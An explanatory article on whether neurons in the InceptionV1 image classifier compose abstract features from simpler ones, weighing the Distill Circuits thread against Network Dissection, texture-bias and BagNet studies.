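# Do neurons in a vision network build abstract features out of simpler ones? The Circuits thread and the test on InceptionV1

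## InceptionV1 and the question put to it

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before. On the usual account of deep learning, the layers detect increasingly abstract features: early ones pick out edges, later ones combine the edges into shapes, and the last ones respond to things like wheels and dog heads. In March 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles that opened with the question of what happens if one takes this account seriously and goes through a single network neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections.

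The network was InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team based mostly at Google built in 2014. Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article *Feature Visualization* had already described the network in the usual way, as detecting edges first, then building textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns. The composition hypothesis holds that neurons compute progressively more abstract, meaningful features by combining features of the preceding layer. It would be false if the neurons didn't respond to anything a person could name, or if they did but the later ones didn't combine the earlier ones in a way a person could understand.

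### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters InceptionV1 as three grids of numbers, each 224 by 224, for red, green and blue. The first layer turns these into 64 new grids of 112 by 112, and each later layer works on the grids from the layer before it. Each grid is a channel, and each number in it is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position of the image. A convolutional layer runs the same detector everywhere, so an edge produces the same response in the top left corner as in the bottom right, but at a different position in the grid.

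The Circuits thread counts each channel as one neuron, however many positions it covers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an earlier Distill article about the same network, uses "neuron" only for one channel at one position. By that definition, the first layer alone would have about 800,000 neurons.

A neuron's response at a position comes from a weighted sum. The neuron has one weight for every channel of the layer before and every relative position within a small window, plus a constant called the bias. For neuron $j$ at position $(x, y)$, the sum (the pre-activation) is

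$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{(u,v)} w_{ji}(u,v)\, a_i(x+u,\, y+v)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ in the layer before, $(u, v)$ runs over the offsets in the window, and $b_j$ is the bias. (Some layers move the window two positions at a time, which halves the grid.) The network then sets negative sums to zero and passes positive ones on unchanged, a step known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$.

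Suppose a toy neuron has three inputs and a bias of −0.4. The first input is a horizontal-line channel one position above the centre, with weight 0.8. The second is the same channel one position below the centre, with weight −0.6. The third is a vertical-line channel at the centre, with weight 1.2. If the input activations are 2, 1 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, which is also the neuron's activation. If the two horizontal-line activations are swapped, so that the stronger line lies below, the sum becomes 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the ReLU turns it into zero. The window still contains the same amount of line, but in a different arrangement. Weights at relative positions matter so much to the thread because they can encode where the parts have to be, as well as which parts.

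Real neurons in InceptionV1 have many more inputs. One in the third layer, which uses a 3×3 window over 64 channels, has 576 weights and a bias. But the sum still depends only on the weights, the bias and the earlier activations, so *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, concludes that someone who understands the features in two neighbouring layers should be able to understand the connections between them too.

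The window also limits what a neuron can respond to. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect it at one position. This patch grows with depth, because each window covers activations that were themselves computed from a window in the layer before. Given the window sizes and steps, a first-layer neuron covers a patch 7 pixels wide, which is too small to detect a dog's head at most sizes, and a third-layer neuron covers 19 pixels. By the fifth layer the widest patches reach 91 pixels, and by the seventh they are nominally wider than the whole image.

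### The architecture

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They called it GoogLeNet, after their team in that year's ImageNet competition, and the name is a homage to LeNet, a pioneering convolutional network. The same design was later called InceptionV1. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Many of the categories were hard to tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The team won with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the correct label was missing from the five highest-ranked labels for about one image in fifteen. That result combined the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image. One network on one crop, which is closer to what the thread studied, had an error of 10.07%.

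After three ordinary convolutional layers come nine "Inception modules", each of which runs four branches in parallel on the same input:

- a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at a single position
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 5×5 convolution
- max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each 3×3 neighbourhood, followed by a 1×1 convolution

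The module then stacks the output channels of all four branches into one layer. It was designed to handle visual information at several scales at once.

In the second and third branches, the 1×1 convolution is a bottleneck meant to save computation. The first module receives 192 channels, and connecting these directly to the 32 neurons of its 5×5 branch would take 153,600 weights. Szegedy and colleagues first reduce the 192 channels to 16, which lowers the number of weights to 15,872. The bottleneck also makes the weights harder to interpret, because no weight links a 5×5 neuron directly to the module's input channels. The Circuits thread therefore multiplies the two sets of weights together and reads the product, called the expanded weights, as a single set. This ignores the ReLU between them.

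In the Circuits thread, the names of ordinary layers start with "conv2d" and the names of modules start with "mixed". The channel counts below come from the architecture table of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Layer | Grid | Output channels | Bottleneck channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | – |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | – |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | – |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 112 |
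| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 160 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 112 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 136 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 152 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 176 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 192 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 192 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 240 |
| Total | | 5,808 | 1,472 |

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its grid, and a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

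### How many neurons are there?

According to the thread's front page, InceptionV1 has "around 10,000 unique neurons", but the layer outputs in the table total 5,808, or 7,280 with the bottlenecks included.

One way to close the gap is to count parts of the network that exist only for training. Szegedy and colleagues worried that the training signal would fade on its way back through so many layers, so they attached two small extra classifiers partway up, to mixed4a and mixed4d, and discarded them after training. Each has 128 convolutional channels, 1,024 further hidden units and its own 1,000 class outputs. Adding the channels and hidden units of both brings the total to 9,584, which rounds to 10,000. Counting the main classifier's 1,000 outputs as well gives 10,584, and counting all three sets of outputs gives 12,584. People working on the network sometimes drew it with these classifiers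 attached. For example, the diagram in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, an article Google announced in 2017, includes their outputs.

This is a guess, though, because no published source seems to show how the thread arrived at about 10,000. Olah's slides about the thread, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, repeat the figure without a breakdown. It may just be a generous rounding. The thread's count for the first five layers, 1,056, matches the output channels in the table if bottlenecks are excluded, and the same rule gives 5,808 for the whole network. The difference between 5,808 and 10,000 matters when someone divides by the total to calculate what share of the network they understand, but not when the number only conveys that a group of people could work through the network by hand.

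### The thread and its choice of network

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020. Its six authors, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all worked at OpenAI. The project had begun about two years earlier, in 2018, when Olah started trying to explain neurons from their weights. Goh extended the work, and Cammarata took it to larger and deeper circuits. The essay makes three claims, which its authors call speculative, about features, the circuits that connect them, and their recurrence in other networks.

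A thread was an experiment in both publishing and research. Distill wanted short articles on single circuits or small families of features, a topic too narrow for a normal machine learning paper, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel and suggest an article there. The thread's previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Distill asked readers to treat the content as early-stage exploratory research. More than 300 people joined the channel, and Olah counted about 20 of them as active. The front page lists nine articles and no separate commentary, so most of the serious objections to this kind of work have to come from elsewhere.

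The group chose InceptionV1 partly because it had already spent years on the network, which Olah's slides call the "obvious target given our investment", and partly because the network was small enough for a collective effort. A third reason appears in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which had picked the same network because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and added that the cause was still under investigation. This makes InceptionV1 a favourable case for the composition hypothesis. Failure here would cast doubt on the hypothesis generally, but success is weaker evidence about networks whose neurons nobody had found so legible beforehand.

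To make claims about single neurons easy to check, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every neuron in the significant layers of InceptionV1 and several other vision networks. The thread identifies neurons by layer and number, so a reader can look up 4c:447 there as neuron 447 of mixed4c. A link to a neuron also makes clear which network is being discussed, which the name alone may not do, since OpenAI half-joked in its announcement that there are five versions of InceptionV1.

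### Features, circuits and two ways of looking at a neuron

Olah and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns one number (a scalar) to each input image, so even the brightness of the top left pixel qualifies. The interesting ones are what they call meaningful features, which respond, even if noisily, to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Such a feature often corresponds to a single neuron, but it can also correspond to a direction, meaning a linear combination of the neurons in one layer (for example, 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another).

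A circuit is then a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them from one layer to the next. Two neurons in convolutional layers are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The connection between two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ is $n_1 W n_2^T$, where $W$ holds the weights between individual neurons, so the definition still works when features don't correspond to single neurons.

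The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. A sample of weaker activations shows how the response tails off. But these images don't show which feature causes the response and which features just happen to accompany it. In Olah's slides, the dataset examples for neuron 4b:409 show dogs' heads. The neuron might detect heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that only grows on heads, and the photographs would look much the same in each case.

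Feature visualization starts from a neuron and generates an image that strongly activates it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure, which begins with random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each round replaces the image $I$ with $I + \eta \nabla_I A_j(I)$, where $A_j(I)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ summed over all positions and $\eta$ is a small step size. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, which is a reason to think the method shows what causes the neuron to activate. For 4b:409, the image combines snout, eyes and fur in roughly the layout of a head, which is evidence against reading the neuron as a snout detector or a fur detector.

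Plain optimization produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in the world, much like adversarial examples (images with small alterations that fool a classifier). To get something a person can interpret, researchers have to push the optimization towards more natural images. They can penalise fine detail, though this also suppresses real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. Or they can add a second model that has learned what photographs look like, but then it is unclear which model a given detail came from. Every feature visualization in the thread reflects such choices.

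A single optimized image can also mislead because there is nothing to compare it with. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, the basic procedure gave a picture with two eyes under a downward curve, which looks like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling each other. Some of these had no eyes, and another had an upward curve, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. However, the penalty can also introduce details, including eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron, because it pushes the images to differ.

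## The case that neurons build abstract features out of simpler ones

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the best-known statement of the hierarchy account in a review of deep learning in *Nature*. They wrote that the first layer of an image classifier typically detects edges at particular orientations and positions. The second typically detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges, even if the edges shift a little. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of these parts. The network learns all of these features from data with a general-purpose procedure, and no engineer designs them.

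The review also explains why a classifier would need several layers. Two photographs of Samoyeds (white, wolf-like dogs) in different poses can have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds can have very similar ones. Useful features must therefore be insensitive to pose and background but sensitive to small differences between the animals. No simple classifier can manage both from raw pixels, but a stack of layers can if each layer makes the representation slightly more selective and more tolerant of irrelevant change. A feature can then be called more abstract if it is unaffected by more of the changes that don't matter for the task.

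The Circuits thread took up a much stronger claim than the one LeCun and colleagues had made. They described what layers do, and hedged with "typically" and "may". Their account could be true even if a layer spread its motifs over hundreds of neurons, none of which responded to anything a person could name. The composition hypothesis, as Distill worded it on the thread's front page, is about "each neuron", which has to build a meaningful feature of its own. People can check this claim one neuron at a time.

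### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded best to an edge of one orientation. Simple cells needed the edge at a fixed position, while complex cells responded to it anywhere within a larger region. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that a simple cell gets its preference by pooling several cells with aligned receptive fields from the lateral geniculate nucleus, an earlier relay station, according to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*. Simple cells also had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions and added up their inputs roughly linearly, according to the criteria listed in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*. This is close to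 the weighted sum a convolutional neuron computes before its ReLU.

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned this picture into a working network. He described Hubel and Wiesel's proposal as a chain of stages, where cells at each stage respond to more complicated features over larger areas and depend less on exact position. He also conceded that the proposal "does not hold in its original form". For example, experiments had found direct connections from the relay station to complex cells, which skip a stage. Fukushima kept the hierarchy as a description of the main stream of information and added higher stages to it, citing reports of cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that responded to triangles, squares or the silhouette of a monkey's hand, almost regardless of the shape's position or size.

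The neocognitron alternates layers of two kinds of cell. An S-cell learns to respond to a particular pattern in the layer before. A C-cell takes its input from S-cells that respond to the same pattern at neighbouring positions, and it responds strongly if at least one of them does, so it tolerates small shifts in the pattern's position. Cells of each kind are grouped into planes, and the cells in a plane share the same weights at different positions, much like a channel of InceptionV1. Fukushima showed the network a set of patterns repeatedly, without labels. By the end, each pattern activated one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other pattern.

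Fukushima's network shows that a hierarchy of feature detectors can recognise shapes. It doesn't show that other networks work this way, because Fukushima designed much of the result into the network. His training rule made each plane of S-cells selective for one feature and stopped two planes from learning the same one. InceptionV1's training doesn't require a neuron to represent a single thing, or anything a person could describe.

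### Measuring units against labelled concepts

Once large convolutional networks worked well, researchers could look for the hierarchy in networks that nobody had designed to have one. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did so in 2013 by visualizing a network's layers. They collected the image patches that activated each unit most and traced activations back through the layers to the pixels. But Bau, Zhou and colleagues pointed out in *Network Dissection* (2017) that someone still has to interpret such pictures. Their method labels units automatically, and it produced the main measurement of the hierarchy before the Circuits thread.

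The method needs images in which people have already marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts from six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most images the labels go down to the pixel. They then ran the images through a network and found, for each unit $k$ (the thread would say neuron), the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The regions above that level, scaled up to the size of the image, form the unit's mask $M_k$. For every concept $c$, with labelled region $L_c$, they computed the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over images:

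$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, cats cover 2,000, and the two share 150. The score is 150 / 2,850, or about 0.053, so the unit passes as a cat detector although 85% of its mask lies outside any cat. But the threshold can't be very high, because every mask is small by construction. Even a perfect detector for something that fills a tenth of the image area would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many detectors they find but not how networks rank against each other.

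To check the labels, they turned to human raters and AlexNet, an earlier classifier with five convolutional layers, in a version trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People had written short descriptions of each unit after seeing the patches that excited it most, and other people had judged whether the descriptions fitted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, broke down the units with accepted descriptions by type:

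| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

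Colours and textures make up 96% of the described units in the first layer and 18% in the fifth, while parts, objects and scenes rise from 4% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of every other architecture they compared by layer, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), though in a version trained on scenes.

The numbers fit the general direction of the account better than its individual steps. If layers assembled parts first and objects afterwards, parts should dominate in some layer, but no layer has more than 17 part detectors, and objects are already the largest group in conv3. This may be partly because Broden has 584 object classes and only 234 part classes. Labeling errors probably contribute too, since raters accepted only 57% of the automatic labels for object units in conv3, and none for the two supposed object units in conv1.

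These detectors would not show that single neurons are special if any mixture of neurons did as well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2013 that they saw no difference in interpretability between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5 by applying a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, and the layers above can undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above on rotated and unrotated versions, which reached almost the same accuracy, 51.7% and 51.9%. So the network doesn't need its neurons to line up with concepts to classify well, but to a large extent they do. This is good evidence that the neuron is a natural place to start looking, at least in AlexNet.

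The kinds of detectors a network learns also depend on its task. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour in grey photographs, which makes sense because its inputs contained no colour. They took this as a sign that units represent what a network needs for its task.

### When a cat detector detects whiskers

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its dataset, Broden, which has no category for lines, curves or corners. Bau and colleagues also dropped words like "left" and "top" when they merged labels. They warned that a unit with an understandable role would score badly if Broden had no word for it.

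The Circuits group found a worse problem when it sorted the neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 by hand. In mixed3b, many units that looked from their dataset examples like detectors of curves, eyes or boundaries weakly matched something else, often objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. Neuron 3b:372 scored highest as a cat detector, but it seems to respond to left-oriented whiskers. Cats have whiskers, so the overlap is real, but the label is still wrong. No threshold would have produced the right label, because the vocabulary had no term for the whiskers' direction.

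Errors like this one make an early layer look more abstract than it is, so correcting them would strengthen the trend with depth. Correcting the same kind of error in a late layer would weaken it. For example, a neuron that responds to fur will overlap with dogs and may be labeled a dog detector, because an overlap score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. The count of objects near the top of the table would then be too high.

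Better labels also wouldn't let Network Dissection show whether neurons build complex features out of simpler ones, because the method compares activations with labels and doesn't examine the weights. Zhou and colleagues cite the compositional structure of the layers as the reason to expect more complex concepts higher up. They measured that increase, but they assumed the composition without testing it.

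### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues wanted to examine the composition directly. They set out their programme as three claims, modelled on the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought their own speculative claims were worth stating in a strong form even if part of that version also proved wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice on how to study networks.

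The claim about features is that they are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The essay makes this claim more cautiously than the thread's front page does. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, its authors believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, is understandable, but they named exceptions that respond to several unrelated things. They also didn't expect the features to be obvious in advance, since some neurons had puzzled them at first and turned out to do something simple.

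Olah and colleagues claim that people can understand circuits as rigorously as they can understand features. They also claim universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, though they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

The claim about circuits rests on the fact that a neuron does little beyond adding up its weighted inputs. If one neuron detects wheels and a later one detects cars, the weight between them at a given position is how much a wheel there counts for or against a car. A car detector should then have positive weights from wheels at the bottom of its input region and from car windows at the top, and Olah and colleagues report a neuron in mixed4c with this arrangement. When they began looking at weights, they expected a mess and were surprised to find so much structure.

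Training plausibly produces weights that people can read because the network learned from photographs of a world in which cars have wheels below and windows above. A cryptographic hash function has no such structure to reflect, so we wouldn't expect to find features like wheels in it. But photographs also contain other regularities, including ones that people don't notice, and a classifier could rely on those instead.

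Understanding the features at both ends of each connection is also not enough to understand the neuron. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, a neuron has 12,800 expanded weights (512 input channels at 25 positions). The strongest few dozen can make sense to a person while thousands of small ones add up to something else. Someone who already knows that a neuron detects cars can also probably invent a reason for most of its inputs. Olah and colleagues proposed a test that is harder to pass with an invented explanation: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

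### Four claims in one hypothesis

The composition hypothesis combines four claims, and evidence against one of them can leave others standing:

1. Describability: neurons respond to properties that a person can put into words.
2. Rising abstraction: these properties become more abstract from the early layers to the late ones.
3. Readable weights: the weights compute later features from earlier ones in a way that makes sense given what the features mean.
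4. Coverage: all this is true of most of the network.

The list omits universality because the hypothesis could be true of InceptionV1 alone. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive without universality, though it would then have to focus on a few important models.

A neuron isn't describable if no description predicts how it responds to new images. The images that excite it might have nothing in common, or it might respond just as strongly to things the description leaves out. The evidence from AlexNet is already mixed, since raters accepted no description for 494 of its 1,376 convolutional units (36%). The accepted descriptions were based on the image patches that excited each unit most, so they weren't checked against its weaker responses. If descriptions fit mixtures of neurons better than single neurons, the front page's version of the hypothesis would be wrong, but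 the claim in *Zoom In* about directions could still be right.

If late neurons responded to the same kinds of thing as early ones, only over a larger patch, that would undermine the claim that features become more abstract with depth. Receptive fields grow with depth anyway, so it isn't enough to show that later neurons respond to bigger patterns. It is hardest to tell what a neuron detects when a texture and an object nearly always occur together. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", but an experiment can separate the two by showing the network fur without a dog, or the shape of a dog without the fur.

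A network could pass both of these tests and still have unreadable weights. It might have edge detectors at the bottom and dog detectors at the top, with connections in between that nobody can follow, and it would score the same on Network Dissection as a network that builds its dog detectors from snout and ear detectors. There would be reason to doubt that the weights are readable if a neuron's strongest inputs had no intelligible relation to what it detects, if people who knew the features that the weights connect couldn't predict the weights' sign and position better than chance, or if edits didn't have the predicted effect.

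Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a handful of well-chosen circuits can be completely convincing even if they are unusual. How much of the network they cover depends on whether coverage is measured by neurons, weights or accuracy. A direct test would keep only the explained weights, set the rest to zero, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. A large drop would show that accuracy depends heavily on the unexplained weights. A small drop would strongly support the claim that neurons build abstract features out of simpler ones, although a few per cent of unexplained weights could still matter a great deal on particular images.

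## The case that vision networks rely on texture and on patterns without meaning

When the Circuits thread began, many researchers doubted that neurons in image classifiers detect anything meaningful. Olah and colleagues conceded that the field was divided and cited the sceptical literature. Some studies suggested that networks classify by texture, by other local structure, or by patterns that people can't perceive. Others suggested that meaningful neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the neurons they found. Olah and colleagues thought that many of these papers were more nuanced than their reputation, since news articles had embraced the strongest versions. They also found it quite common for people to believe that networks recognise only texture.

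These objections challenge different parts of the composition hypothesis. If the late layers only detect textures such as fur and feathers, features don't become much more abstract with depth. If neurons respond to patterns nobody can perceive, most or all of them can't be described. None of the sceptical studies traced weights from one layer to the next, so they don't directly test whether the weights are readable. But readable weights would explain little if the neurons they connect had no meaning.

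### Cats with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compares two explanations of how convolutional networks recognise objects. The "shape hypothesis" is essentially the account in the review by LeCun and colleagues, in which the features are increasingly complex shapes. The "texture hypothesis" is that an object's texture matters more than its overall shape. The paper defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a photograph packed with bottles counts as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape.

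The first experiment compared people and networks on ordinary photographs and on versions with information removed. Both recognised almost all of the originals, and did equally well in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on drawings of the edges. These gaps suggest that the networks rely on texture, but they could also arise because none of the networks had trained on silhouettes or drawings, and networks tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of images.

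Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that looked more natural but contained contradictory evidence. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to produce things like a cat with the skin of an elephant. The material was 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the experiment had classified every one of these correctly beforehand. Of the 1,280 combinations, 80 paired a category with itself and didn't count. The score was

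$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that matched the object's shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that matched its texture. Answers that matched neither dropped out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. AlexNet scored 42.9%, and two deeper networks that researchers often use for comparison, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, scored 17.2% and 22.1%. The GoogLeNet weights came from a public collection for the software package Caffe, so they are probably not the ones the Circuits thread studied, but this is still the closest the texture experiments come to testing the thread's network.

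The bias doesn't seem to come from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81%. The task was harder, and the network reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the same architecture on ordinary ImageNet. So convolutional layers can learn to use shape when texture doesn't help, but InceptionV1 learned from ordinary photographs, in which texture predicts the label very well.

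### How much a small patch is worth

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can do with no access to overall shape. They modified ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which stops the receptive fields from growing. The resulting networks, called BagNets, compute evidence for every class from each small patch separately and then average it:

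$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features computed from that patch alone, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The order of the patches does not affect the average. A BagNet would give a higher bicycle score to five unconnected wheels than to a normal photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet using patches 17 pixels wide reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%, about two points below InceptionV1's single-crop accuracy. A classifier could therefore, in principle, get most of InceptionV1's accuracy from patches no larger than those InceptionV1's early layers cover.

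The patches that contributed most evidence show that the BagNets identified book jackets mainly by the text on them. The networks also confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites that carried text. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. Fingers are easy to describe, but a network that recognises a fish by the fingers holding it hasn't built its representation of the fish from fins and scales.

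The BagNet's success undermines the argument that networks must assemble parts into whole objects to classify ImageNet. It is no evidence against building features from simpler ones within patches 33 pixels wide, because a BagNet is still a deep network and can combine edges into letters, beaks and eyes at that scale.

Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to test whether ordinary networks use the same strategy. The class scores of VGG-16 correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. They called this only a first hint, since two networks can arrive at similar scores in different ways. They then scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves local features but destroys their arrangement. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

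Another comparison tested for interactions between distant parts of an image. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to an image when someone greys out patch $i$. If the patches are far enough apart, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

so greying out several patches together costs exactly as much evidence as the sum of the separate losses. In a network that detects whether wheels lie below windows, the equality should fail, because the value of a wheel depends on whether the window is there. VGG-16 came close to satisfying it for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more.

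They also used the BagNets to find the important parts of an image, then masked those parts for other networks. Masking the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels that the 33-pixel BagNet ranked highest, about 13% of an image, lowered the average probability of the leading class to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in the deeper ResNet-152. So ordinary networks depend on many of the same local details, but to different degrees. The texture-synthesis method doesn't work on ResNets at all, possibly because ResNets have stronger interactions between parts of an image.

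Brendel and Bethge seem right to conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part". The evidence is strong for VGG-16 but weaker for the deeper networks, and the comparison didn't include InceptionV1. VGG-16 also had the strongest texture bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, so it is probably a poor guide to how much InceptionV1 relies on texture.

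### A texture answer can hide a shape feature

A network's answers to images whose shape and texture conflict show which evidence was weighted more heavily, but not which features the network contains. Suppose a network has a feature for cat shapes and another for elephant skin, and both have an activation of 1 on an image of a cat with elephant skin. If the final layer multiplies the shape evidence by 1.0 and the texture evidence by 1.2, the network answers "elephant", by 1.2 to 1.0. If every image in the test worked out like this, the network's shape bias would be 0%, even though it had a working shape feature that supplied nearly half of the evidence.

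There is some evidence that real networks are like this. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, summarise earlier studies as finding that the deeper layers contain shape features, but that the networks don't consistently use them for classification. Olah and colleagues offer as a counterexample a circuit in InceptionV1 that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, although a jumble of eyes, fur and snout might have been enough to detect a dog.

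If this defence is right, and shape features exist but have little effect on the network's answer, someone could describe every one of them correctly and still not explain why the network classifies images as it does. The texture result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that neurons detect shapes, but stronger evidence against the claim that these neurons account for most of the network's accuracy.

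### From texture to local shape

Burgert and colleagues also objected to the cue-conflict test. The texture images contain colour, contours and parts of silhouettes, so a "texture" answer may be a response to any of these. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background, where there is no competing shape, and a convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

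A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they filled silhouettes with a conflicting texture and left the surroundings white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. They found these images harder to interpret than the main set, which separates shape and texture more cleanly. Still, the size of the bias evidently depends on how the images are made.

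Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is suppressed, instead of putting cues in conflict. They chose 50 images for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

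| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
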